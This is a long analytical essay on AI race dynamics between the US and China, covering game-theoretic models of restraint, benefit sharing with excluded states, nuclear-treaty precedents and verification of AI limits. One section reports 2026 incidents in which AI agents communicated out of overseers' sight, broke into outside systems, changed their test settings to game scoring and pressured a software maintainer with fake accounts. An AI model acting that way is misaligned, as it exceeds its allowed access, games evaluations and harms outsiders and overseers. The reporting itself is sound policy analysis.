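Suppose two fully hostile teams each have a skill level between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own level or the other's. Each cuts its care to 0.5, where 1 means full precautions, because below that the added risk of disaster outweighs the better chance of winning. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and with five teams it rises to 80%. If the two teams were only half as hostile, both would take full precautions.

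Surprisingly, information makes things worse. If two fully hostile teams know each other's skill, the better one can take only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it sets its care at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The risk averages 67% across all the leads that chance might produce. American and Chinese developers are in roughly this position, since public tests show who is ahead to within a few months. Hiding the results would not clearly help, because secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

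### A game for two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, replace the teams with two countries. Each chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other will choose. One of them is certain to build AGI. Four numbers decide the result:

- A is what AGI is worth to the country that builds it first.
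- B is what it is worth to the other country, which can still adopt it later.
- x is the chance that a country going at the normal pace comes first while its rival races. It is less than 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them races.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. If both countries hold back, each can expect 60, halfway between 100 and 20. A country that races alone has a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 20, so it can expect 76, which is 16 more before accounting for the risk. The other country can expect 44. The shared cost c is then subtracted from every result in which at least one country races.

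| | If c is 10 | If c is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races alone | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other | 51 for the racer, 19 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 35 each |

When c is 10, a state gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 66 and holding back yields 60. If the rival races, racing yields 50 and holding back yields 34. Both therefore race and get 50, though each would get 60 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the report's title.

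When c is 25, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and 51 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is stable too, because a country that stopped alone would get 19 instead of 35. This is a coordination game, in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but can still end up racing.

In general, mutual restraint can last if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). A government can therefore help sustain restraint by raising B, the value of second place, for example by sharing the benefits of AI ("Does leaving most states out make restraint easier or harder?"). If rivals soon copied the winner ("Does an early lead in AI last?") and B rose to 60, the gain from racing alone would fall from 16 to 8, and a shared cost of 10 would be enough for restraint to last.

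With the same numbers and c at 25, a country should hold back if it sees more than a 64% chance that its rival will. With c at 100, the chance need only exceed 16%. Some trust is always needed, however large c is, because in the model the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. A country that is sure its rival is racing therefore gains 16 by joining in. Abraham and colleagues accept that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If the added danger were great enough, a country could have reason to hold back even if its rival raced.

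### Loss of control as a shared cost

The cost c covers several dangers, including war between great powers and terrorists' use of AI to make weapons. Of these, loss of control most clearly threatens both sides. If an American system escaped its makers' control and began pursuing its own goals, China would be in as much danger as the United States, despite having had no say in how carefully the Americans built it.

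Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they mostly don't know why a system behaves as it does, as Rendall and colleagues explain. A system that has only learned to pass tests can look the same as one with the intended goal until people use it for something new. A system can also reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a very capable one could resist its makers without being hostile to them. In the 2023 survey of AI experts that the paper cites, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The paper also quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

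Small differences in opinion about the risk of losing control of AI can change whether a country races or accepts mutual restraint. Suppose a country counts loss of control as a loss of 1,000, ten times what it would gain from being first. If it thinks racing adds one percentage point to the risk, its expected loss from racing, c, is 10 and it races. If it thinks racing adds 2.5 points, c is 25 and it would accept mutual restraint. No test available today can measure the risk to within 1.5 points.

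### Money earned before AGI

AI companies earn money from each new model long before anyone builds AGI, so in a second version of the RAND game, the countries play in rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries collect the returns from their latest AI.

Suppose each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, so that the countries collect an average of nine rounds of returns before it arrives. With c at 25, holding back is worth 60 and racing alone is worth 51. If racing earns more than 1 extra unit per round, the extra earnings over nine rounds exceed that difference of 9, and racing becomes the better choice. One unit is only a hundredth of what AGI is worth to the winner, so ordinary commercial gain can break an agreement that fear of catastrophe would otherwise have sustained.

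Restraint is easier when AGI is close, because states have less time to earn from racing. If the chance that AGI arrives rises to 50% per round, holding back stays in a state's interest until racing earns 9 units more. A limit is therefore hardest to agree on when the danger still looks distant.

In this version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it whatever the other does, so a country that cheats keeps its head start until AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries can punish cheating. Both hold back until one of them races, and after that both race permanently, so a country that cheats races alone for only one round.

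Punishment deters cheating more when countries earn less once both are racing. If they earn no more than they did under mutual restraint, a country must gain an extra 26 units in its one round of cheating to come out ahead, compared with 1 unit without punishment. If mutual racing is as profitable as racing alone, that threshold rises only to 2.6. AI looks closer to the second case. An American company can earn more from a better model even if Chinese models also improve, since many of its customers would not or could not buy Chinese ones. Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other cheats ("Could limits on advanced AI be checked and enforced?").

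In the RAND game, governments decide how fast to develop AI. In the United States, companies mostly make that decision, and they collect the returns from each round while everyone shares the harm. A company may therefore race even when its government, given the same facts, would prefer to hold back.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence and, unlike the RAND game, allows one state to start ahead of the other. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe for both.

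The model has four possible outcomes. The examples in the table use its formulas for a contest where the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the difference between winning and losing.

| Outcome | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Level rivals, catastrophe costs less than 1.6 |
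| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Level rivals, catastrophe costs 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Level rivals, catastrophe costs more than 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Clear leader, catastrophe costs less than 3.9 |

American opponents of a pause fear subversion. In the example, the laggard has only a 5% chance of winning if both states pause. Racing while the leader pauses raises that to 18%, which the laggard may think worth the danger. The leader is still right to pause, because it keeps an 82% chance of winning safely. If it raced too, it would win 95% of the time, but the risk of catastrophe would cut its chance of a safe win to 81%.

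This result is less reassuring than it looks because a state that pauses in the model can still win, which makes the model's "pause" closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. Under a real moratorium, a leader that stopped work would lose its advantage once the laggard caught up, which might take six to nine months for the United States and China.

The 15% figure is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which the typical researcher put the risk of human extinction at around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on that scale. If racing carried a 5% risk, a pause between evenly matched rivals would require the loss from catastrophe to be 2.9 instead of 1.6. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be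 safe. But readers can put another risk figure into the same formulas.

### The case for racing

The best argument for racing accepts that AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If the United States were well ahead when AI began to improve itself, it could use part of its lead to make the technology safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country with a rival just behind it could do neither. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this reasoning, since the leader in it can take more care when its lead is longer.

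*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in the same year for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". People who hold this view fear that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, perhaps over other countries as well. Anyone who thinks such an outcome would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept a good deal of risk to prevent it.

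Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but add two arguments in its favour. Researchers may need very capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, in order to learn how to make such models safe. And if AGI will cure diseases, more people will die of them the longer it takes to develop.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why a state might build superintelligence even if it took the danger seriously. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese domination. If Washington considers these two outcomes equally bad, building superintelligence halves its risk.

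If a Chinese project also had a 10% chance of escaping control, however, American restraint would be safer for humanity, because it would cut the risk of such an escape from 10% to 2%. A state can therefore act rationally for its own security and still make everyone less safe, including its own citizens. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to less than 10%, holding back would be the safer choice for the United States too.

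### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army. They think this makes racing self-defeating. China would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival. If its spies could steal the results, the American lead would disappear, and if they couldn't, China might attack before the project was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's elected government.

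They therefore give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, compared with 64% in the RAND example. But this conclusion is largely built into the payoffs, since they make winning the race worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

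The argument is also aimed at people who expect AI to bring military domination. A government that expects only faster growth and better weapons can accept all of it and keep racing. Katzke and Futerman answer that the United States can keep a general lead in technology without a superintelligence project. They think such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That claim was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the companies that say they are aiming for superintelligence are trying to get there by improving the models they sell to businesses.

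Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and being left behind 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because they think its dangers are greater than its supporters admit. They then lower racing alone to 3 because a small lead may not bring domination, so a state no longer gains by racing if the other side holds back.

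But racing is no worse than holding back if the rival holds back, and it is better than being left behind if the rival races, so on these numbers a nervous government would race anyway. The tables count the extra danger only when both sides race, though a lone racer could lose control too. If they also counted some of that danger for a lone racer, racing alone would be worth less than 3 and mutual restraint would be stable, as in the RAND game with c at 25. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's own racing makes a rival more likely to do so.

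The case for holding back is more convincing on safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests also lose much of their value, because the race makes it hard for a developer to stop after finding that a model is dangerous. So even if safety research needs frontier models, getting them faster doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

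Rendall and colleagues see further gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then accept American terms. The US government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report a comment that supports this doubt. When a reporter asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way". A lead can give a state time to work on safety only if the state is willing to let the lead shrink. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale when it limited the release of Mythos, but it didn't stop developing new models.

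Rendall and colleagues also propose giving safety research away, which needs little trust because no state gains if its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't perfect, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while some methods for making AI follow instructions also make it more useful. Sharing those methods could help a rival in the race.

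### The 2026 incidents

In all these models, restraint depends on how much danger leaders believe there is. Rendall and colleagues think that without concrete evidence, policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In the summer of 2026, policymakers got some evidence, but it was about less capable systems.

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Those that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot", said that five agents also ran commands on its research computers and changed the test's settings.

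By 9 September Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems.

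A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, and says the original incident did no harm.

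None of these incidents was the loss of control that worries Rendall and colleagues, because people stopped the agents, which were trying to do well at a task and showed no clear sign of wanting power for its own sake. Companies can also prevent some such incidents without slowing down. Anthropic, for instance, cut its internal tests off from the live internet. But the agents did break rules to reach a goal, and some of the harm fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, as assumed in the RAND game.

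### Have leaders changed their minds?

The US government wavered in May, before these incidents. Shivaram noticed a shift in how Trump and people around him talked about AI (*How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*, 2026). The White House was considering an executive order on AI after the debut of Mythos. Fortune reported that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg then called Trump to object (*Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026). Trump postponed the order, saying it could hurt the AI industry, the Associated Press reported (*Trump says he is postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

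By September some company leaders wanted to go further than that order's opponents had allowed. On 12 September Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as did Musk, who had lobbied against the order four months earlier. Leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

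Someone who fears the shared cost but doesn't trust rivals to stop would ask for a "coordinated" slowdown, as in the RAND game with c at 25. It would also suit companies that are already ahead, because a general slowdown would make them harder to overtake. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

Trump's public view of the danger had hardly changed. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he called the dire warnings exaggerated, blamed "negative forces" for raising things "that won't happen", and said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for winning, but he also calls for using the lead to work on safety.

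American voters are more cautious than their president. Roussel and colleagues use polls to argue that people around the world increasingly fear superintelligence, which would make a moratorium more likely. In 2023, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, 61% thought it posed risks to humanity, and about 60% supported a six-month pause. In 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

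These polls show lasting support for caution, but they don't show that it is growing, because each asked a different question. They also covered only Americans, and the Future of Life Institute ran the one from 2025. Roussel and colleagues also point to government action, such as President Biden's 2023 order that made developers share safety test results, but Trump has since revoked it.

The politics could still change. A Vanderbilt University poll cited in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) found that more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI. Many voters have more immediate worries than loss of control. Superville and Tang describe people in both parties who object to data centres because of electricity bills, water and farmland. Their opposition could nonetheless slow the American build-out.

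Accidents could also give a state reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a country that races might cause small accidents, provoke a public backlash and lose momentum. If lawsuits and new rules followed every accident, neglecting safety would no longer be the fastest way to AGI, and the main reason to race would disappear.

For now, the obstacle is that restraint requires both governments to fear the shared cost, c. The RAND game assumes they always agree on c, but suppose Beijing thinks it is 25 and Washington thinks it is 10. Washington then races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but it can see that Washington won't, so it races too.

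## Does leaving most states out make restraint easier or harder?

Leaving most states out probably makes it easier to reach a first agreement limiting advanced AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models. But it would also make the agreement harder to keep. Excluded states would have less reason to respect limits they did not help set, and within a few years some of them might be able to build dangerous AI themselves or take in developers who wanted to escape the limits.

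### Why a small group can agree more easily

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a system of limits could plausibly start with an agreement between the United States and China, who would then each bring in their allies. The two countries have most of the world's AI compute, and America's allies make most of the chips and chipmaking tools. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

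Each new capable state would make an agreement more fragile. Suppose each one is 95% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, and a single defection restarts the race. An agreement then has a 90% chance of surviving with two states, 60% with ten, and 36% with twenty. Small states often follow larger ones, so the real decline might be gentler. Barnett expects it to be steeper if more countries stop aligning with either Washington or Beijing, because the two powers could no longer speak for them.

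An agreement among a few states might not be enough for long. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would then take 1,000 in about four years at the slowest rate, or in just over one year at the fastest. India's government has already gathered 38,000 chips of various kinds. Unless the agreement also slowed research, it would soon have to include more countries or set much lower limits.

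### Why excluded states may not cooperate

Limits set by the two leaders could look like a cartel, in which established producers agree to keep out competitors. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, though its main purpose would be to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes much further by allowing only its members to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

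The objection is stronger against some limits than others. A ban on very large training runs would mainly restrict American and Chinese companies. It wouldn't affect Kenya, because Kenya can't afford such runs. By contrast, a ban on selling chips to outsiders would protect those American and Chinese companies from future competitors.

Bad actors could also take refuge in excluded states. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) considers this perhaps the best argument for a global system, since such actors can move or hide their location. Bitcoin mining shows how fast computing can move. China banned it in mid-2021, and Kazakhstan's share of global mining rose from about 8% to 18% between April and August of that year.

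AI developers would find this harder because they need much scarcer chips and far larger buildings, though researchers can fly abroad and a trained model fits on a hard drive. Barnett thinks the leading powers could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but not if those states already held large numbers of untracked chips. Barnett therefore suggests renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres but leave the renters dependent on the countries that set the limits.

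A slowdown could also delay growth and medicine that poorer countries need. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and that about 590 million still will in 2030 at the current rate of improvement. Malaria alone kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly in Africa, so if AI would have ended the disease, each year of delay would mean about that many more deaths.

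However, Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, which poorer countries have barely begun to do. People in those countries would also die in a global catastrophe. A delay that cut the risk of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save about 800,000 lives on average, more than malaria kills in a year. The comparison depends on two numbers that nobody knows, and under a US–China agreement, those two governments would choose them for everyone else.

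### The nuclear bargain

The best-known precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

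The superpowers' first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how other states objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Some of these states were close to being able to build a bomb, so Washington and Moscow had to listen, and they began revising the treaty in late 1967. Article IV now commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Some historians doubt that the United States meant this as a trade, but the paper shows that the promise was essential to winning the other states' support.

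The nuclear powers have kept their promise to share civilian nuclear technology fairly well. South Korea dropped a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bought American reactors and now exports its own. But India, which never joined the treaty and has tested nuclear weapons, gained access to the same civilian nuclear trade in 2008.

The five powers' record on disarmament is much worse. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, and it has about 12,000 now. All five still have nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

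Only nine states have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American protection of allies. The evidence on sharing civilian nuclear technology is mixed. Several studies they cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of these also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. That may be because states that never wanted a bomb were more willing to sign.

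Even with this success, the NPT is a discouraging model for AI in two ways. First, India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has survived those four failures, but the draft superintelligence treaty treats even one state building superintelligence as comparable to a large nuclear war. Second, the NPT restrained the states that were behind while the leaders kept racing for nearly two decades, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders.

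The superpowers also had a shared reason to sign the NPT. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments signing an AI agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Trump's dismissal of the danger suggests that the US government does not fear AI that much.

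### Could sharing technology stop an AI race?

Stafford and Trager model an exchange like the NPT's between a leader and a laggard in AI. Each can pay for research, which sometimes produces a valuable discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. One future discovery, nobody knows which, will be a transformative AI that rewards whoever makes it first and hurts the other. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

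When ordinary AI is fairly profitable and the stakes are high, the deal holds only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind prefers to race because its chance of winning is good enough. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it won't share. Higher stakes can help, because they make the leader more afraid of a race. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 units to 1, the leader refused to share at any gap.

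A deal to keep the laggard from racing sometimes fails if the leader offers money but works if it offers technology. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The laggard can foresee this, so it races while it still has a chance. Shared technology keeps it close enough to the leader to threaten to race again. In some versions of the model, the deal holds even when one side can't observe what the other is doing.

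The deal has a large drawback for China, which would have to let the United States build transformative AI first. It also does little for states that are far behind, because the leader shares with them only if they would otherwise do research and cause damaging accidents, so China might get an offer but Kenya would not. Stafford and Trager accept that their model leaves out third parties, and that a pact that delays useful AI could make the rest of the world worse off.

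### Sharing benefits with a rival

The game by Abraham and colleagues gives a simpler reason to share. In the table, second place is worth 60, up from 20 in the earlier example. Being first to AGI is still worth 100, and racing still lowers both countries' payoffs by 10.

| | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 80 each |
| One races alone | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other | 78 for the racer, 62 for the other |
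| Both race | 50 each | 70 each |

The gain from racing alone falls from 16 to 8, below the shared cost of 10, so mutual restraint becomes stable. The winner could achieve the same result by giving 20 of its own 100 to the runner-up, leaving 80 for first place and 40 for second.

It also remains stable for both countries to race, so sharing doesn't remove the need for trust. With second place worth 60, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. If the extra 40 depends on a promise to share, both countries must also think the winner is at least 75% likely to keep it.

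This game has only two countries, and both can build AGI, so it leaves no states out. Suppose a third country could also build AGI and was certain to race. The first two would suffer the shared harm whatever they did, so racing would give each of them an advantage without adding to that harm, and both would race. If the danger grew with each extra racer, they might still hold back.

A country that can't build AGI affects the race much less than one that can. It would suffer if others raced, but it can't choose to race or hold back itself. Sharing benefits with it may be fair, but doing so doesn't make the United States or China more likely to hold back. If the leading countries have only 40 units of benefit to give away, for example, whatever they give to poor countries leaves less to reassure each other.

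### What states could share

Dennis and colleagues list three things leading states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They suggest tying any of these to safety rules, so a country that broke the rules would lose the benefits.

Sharing chips and training methods would give poorer countries the most independence, but it could also create new competitors. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled sharing of compute, algorithms and data, and cites the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's patent rules as a precedent. Those rules require rich countries to encourage transfers to the poorest ones but set no amount.

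Giving others access to finished models is safer for the leaders, who can monitor use and withdraw access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leader can also use this control to coerce others.

Sharing money would not spread dangerous technology, but the sums would have to be large. A 1% levy on the $775 billion that five American companies are likely to invest in 2026 would raise only about $11 for each person in extreme poverty.

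Other proposals add a penalty for staying out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes restricting outsiders' access to the most advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan under which states that met safety standards would limit trade in AI products with those that did not. Both penalties are strongest while the United States and its allies control the supply of chips. If Chinese companies could sell good chips abroad, the penalties would work only with China's help.

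### What leverage do excluded states have?

Some excluded states have minerals to bargain with. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than 70% of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. In 2025 it limited cobalt exports to raise the price. It also offered the United States access to its minerals while seeking help against Rwandan-backed rebels. Washington brokered a peace agreement that June, though fighting continued. Congo has less to bargain with over AI chips, because China produces about 98% of the world's gallium, one of the metals chipmakers use.

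The United Arab Emirates had energy and sites for data centres, which helped it get American chips, but it also had a lot of money to invest. Kenya has geothermal power but little money, and Microsoft could build elsewhere if Kenya asked for too much.

Large markets and diplomatic skill matter more. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India have gained influence by putting off a choice between Washington and Beijing, siding with each on selected issues, and mediating between their rules. When India hosted the international AI summit, it stressed impact and the sharing of benefits. That emphasis served countries with little AI of their own but also shifted attention away from limits on dangerous AI.

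Winning a vote at the UN is easier than enforcing the result. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Competition between the two leaders may help excluded states more than votes do. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 China was courting developing countries while the G7 discussed which "trusted partners" should get American models. In July, 29 countries, including Brazil and ten African states, signed up to a Chinese-led AI organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In November, the United States and nine partners signed their own declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains, which the Beijing-based Science and Technology Daily attacked in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI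 Cooperation* (2026). A country that both sides want can ask for better terms. But the more countries avoid choosing a side, the harder it becomes for the two powers to bring everyone else into an agreement, which Barnett's plan requires them to do.

The clearest case of a poorer state winning a share of a technology's benefits comes from medicine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, the organisation's members agreed that manufacturers using shared samples should provide some of their vaccines or other help in return.

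Indonesia succeeded because it had something the vaccine makers needed and couldn't get elsewhere. In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be cooperation with enforcement. Malaysia or the Emirates could refuse to report the chips on their territory until they got something in return. Most low-income countries have too few chips for such a refusal to matter.

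## Could limits on advanced AI be checked and enforced?

Governments can already find most of the world's large AI data centres and estimate how many chips they hold. They can't yet reliably check what a rival is doing with those chips, which most limits on advanced AI would require. Engineers could probably develop much of the technology for these checks within a few years, but by then better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models with too few chips for others to notice. Enforcing limits would be even harder than checking them, because the two states that most need limiting are also the hardest to punish.

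### What inspectors would need to see

| What a treaty could limit | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|
| The size of training runs | How many calculations each run used, and that nobody hid a run |
| Data centres | Where every large group of chips is, and how many chips it contains |
| AI that does AI research | What a developer's models and researchers are working on |
| Military uses, such as AI that picks targets | The software inside weapons and command systems |

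Data centres are the easiest to check because they are large and expensive. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), states can verify the amount of compute, its location and how much of it goes to training, either now or in the near future. Automated research is harder to check because an agent improving the next model may run on the same chips and draw the same power as an agent fixing a bank's software. Military software is harder still because an army could reinstall a banned program in a drone soon after inspectors leave.

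In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' job into two parts. Inspectors must check that the work a state declares follows the rules, and that the state has declared all its large-scale work. A state could pass the first check while training a banned model in a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues add that the rules themselves could be inadequate. For example, a state could train a dangerous model with fewer calculations than the treaty allows.

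### Why some technologies are easier to control

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, nearly all of which also have civilian uses. They find that two features affect the chances of an agreement. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating. If armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, inspections also reveal more information unrelated to cheating.

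| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible without close inspection |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why the second feature matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside and take samples. States accept this because an enrichment plant reveals little about their other weapons or industries. Inspectors also know what quantity to look for, since the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. AI has no such quantity, and someone can copy a model without removing anything from the building.

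AI belongs with drones and cyber weapons in the bottom right of the table, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Suppose Chinese inspectors wanted to confirm that an American data centre was not training a banned model. If they read the code and training data, they would learn methods that had cost the developer billions of dollars to find. If the data centre also served the Pentagon, they might learn what Pentagon analysts were looking for and what their models tended to miss. For these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

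The theory does not account for changes in politics, and frightened governments may accept more exposure than it predicts. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But the theory predicts that states will accept close inspection of technologies like nuclear weapons, so this example is weaker evidence than it looks.

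Lawfare describes "privacy-preserving" computation, in which a developer runs an agreed test on its secret model and gives the inspector only the result, with proof that the test ran correctly. If this worked for frontier models, it would move AI closer to nuclear technology in the table, as something hard to check but possible to inspect without exposing much else. The method would not reveal a second model that the developer had never declared.

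### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories make them. Chips already in use are harder to find, especially smuggled ones. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

A register also needs a way to show that chips have stayed where they should be. One method is to send a chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. The check doesn't show what the chip is doing.

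American companies have said different things in public and in private about whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking rules in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

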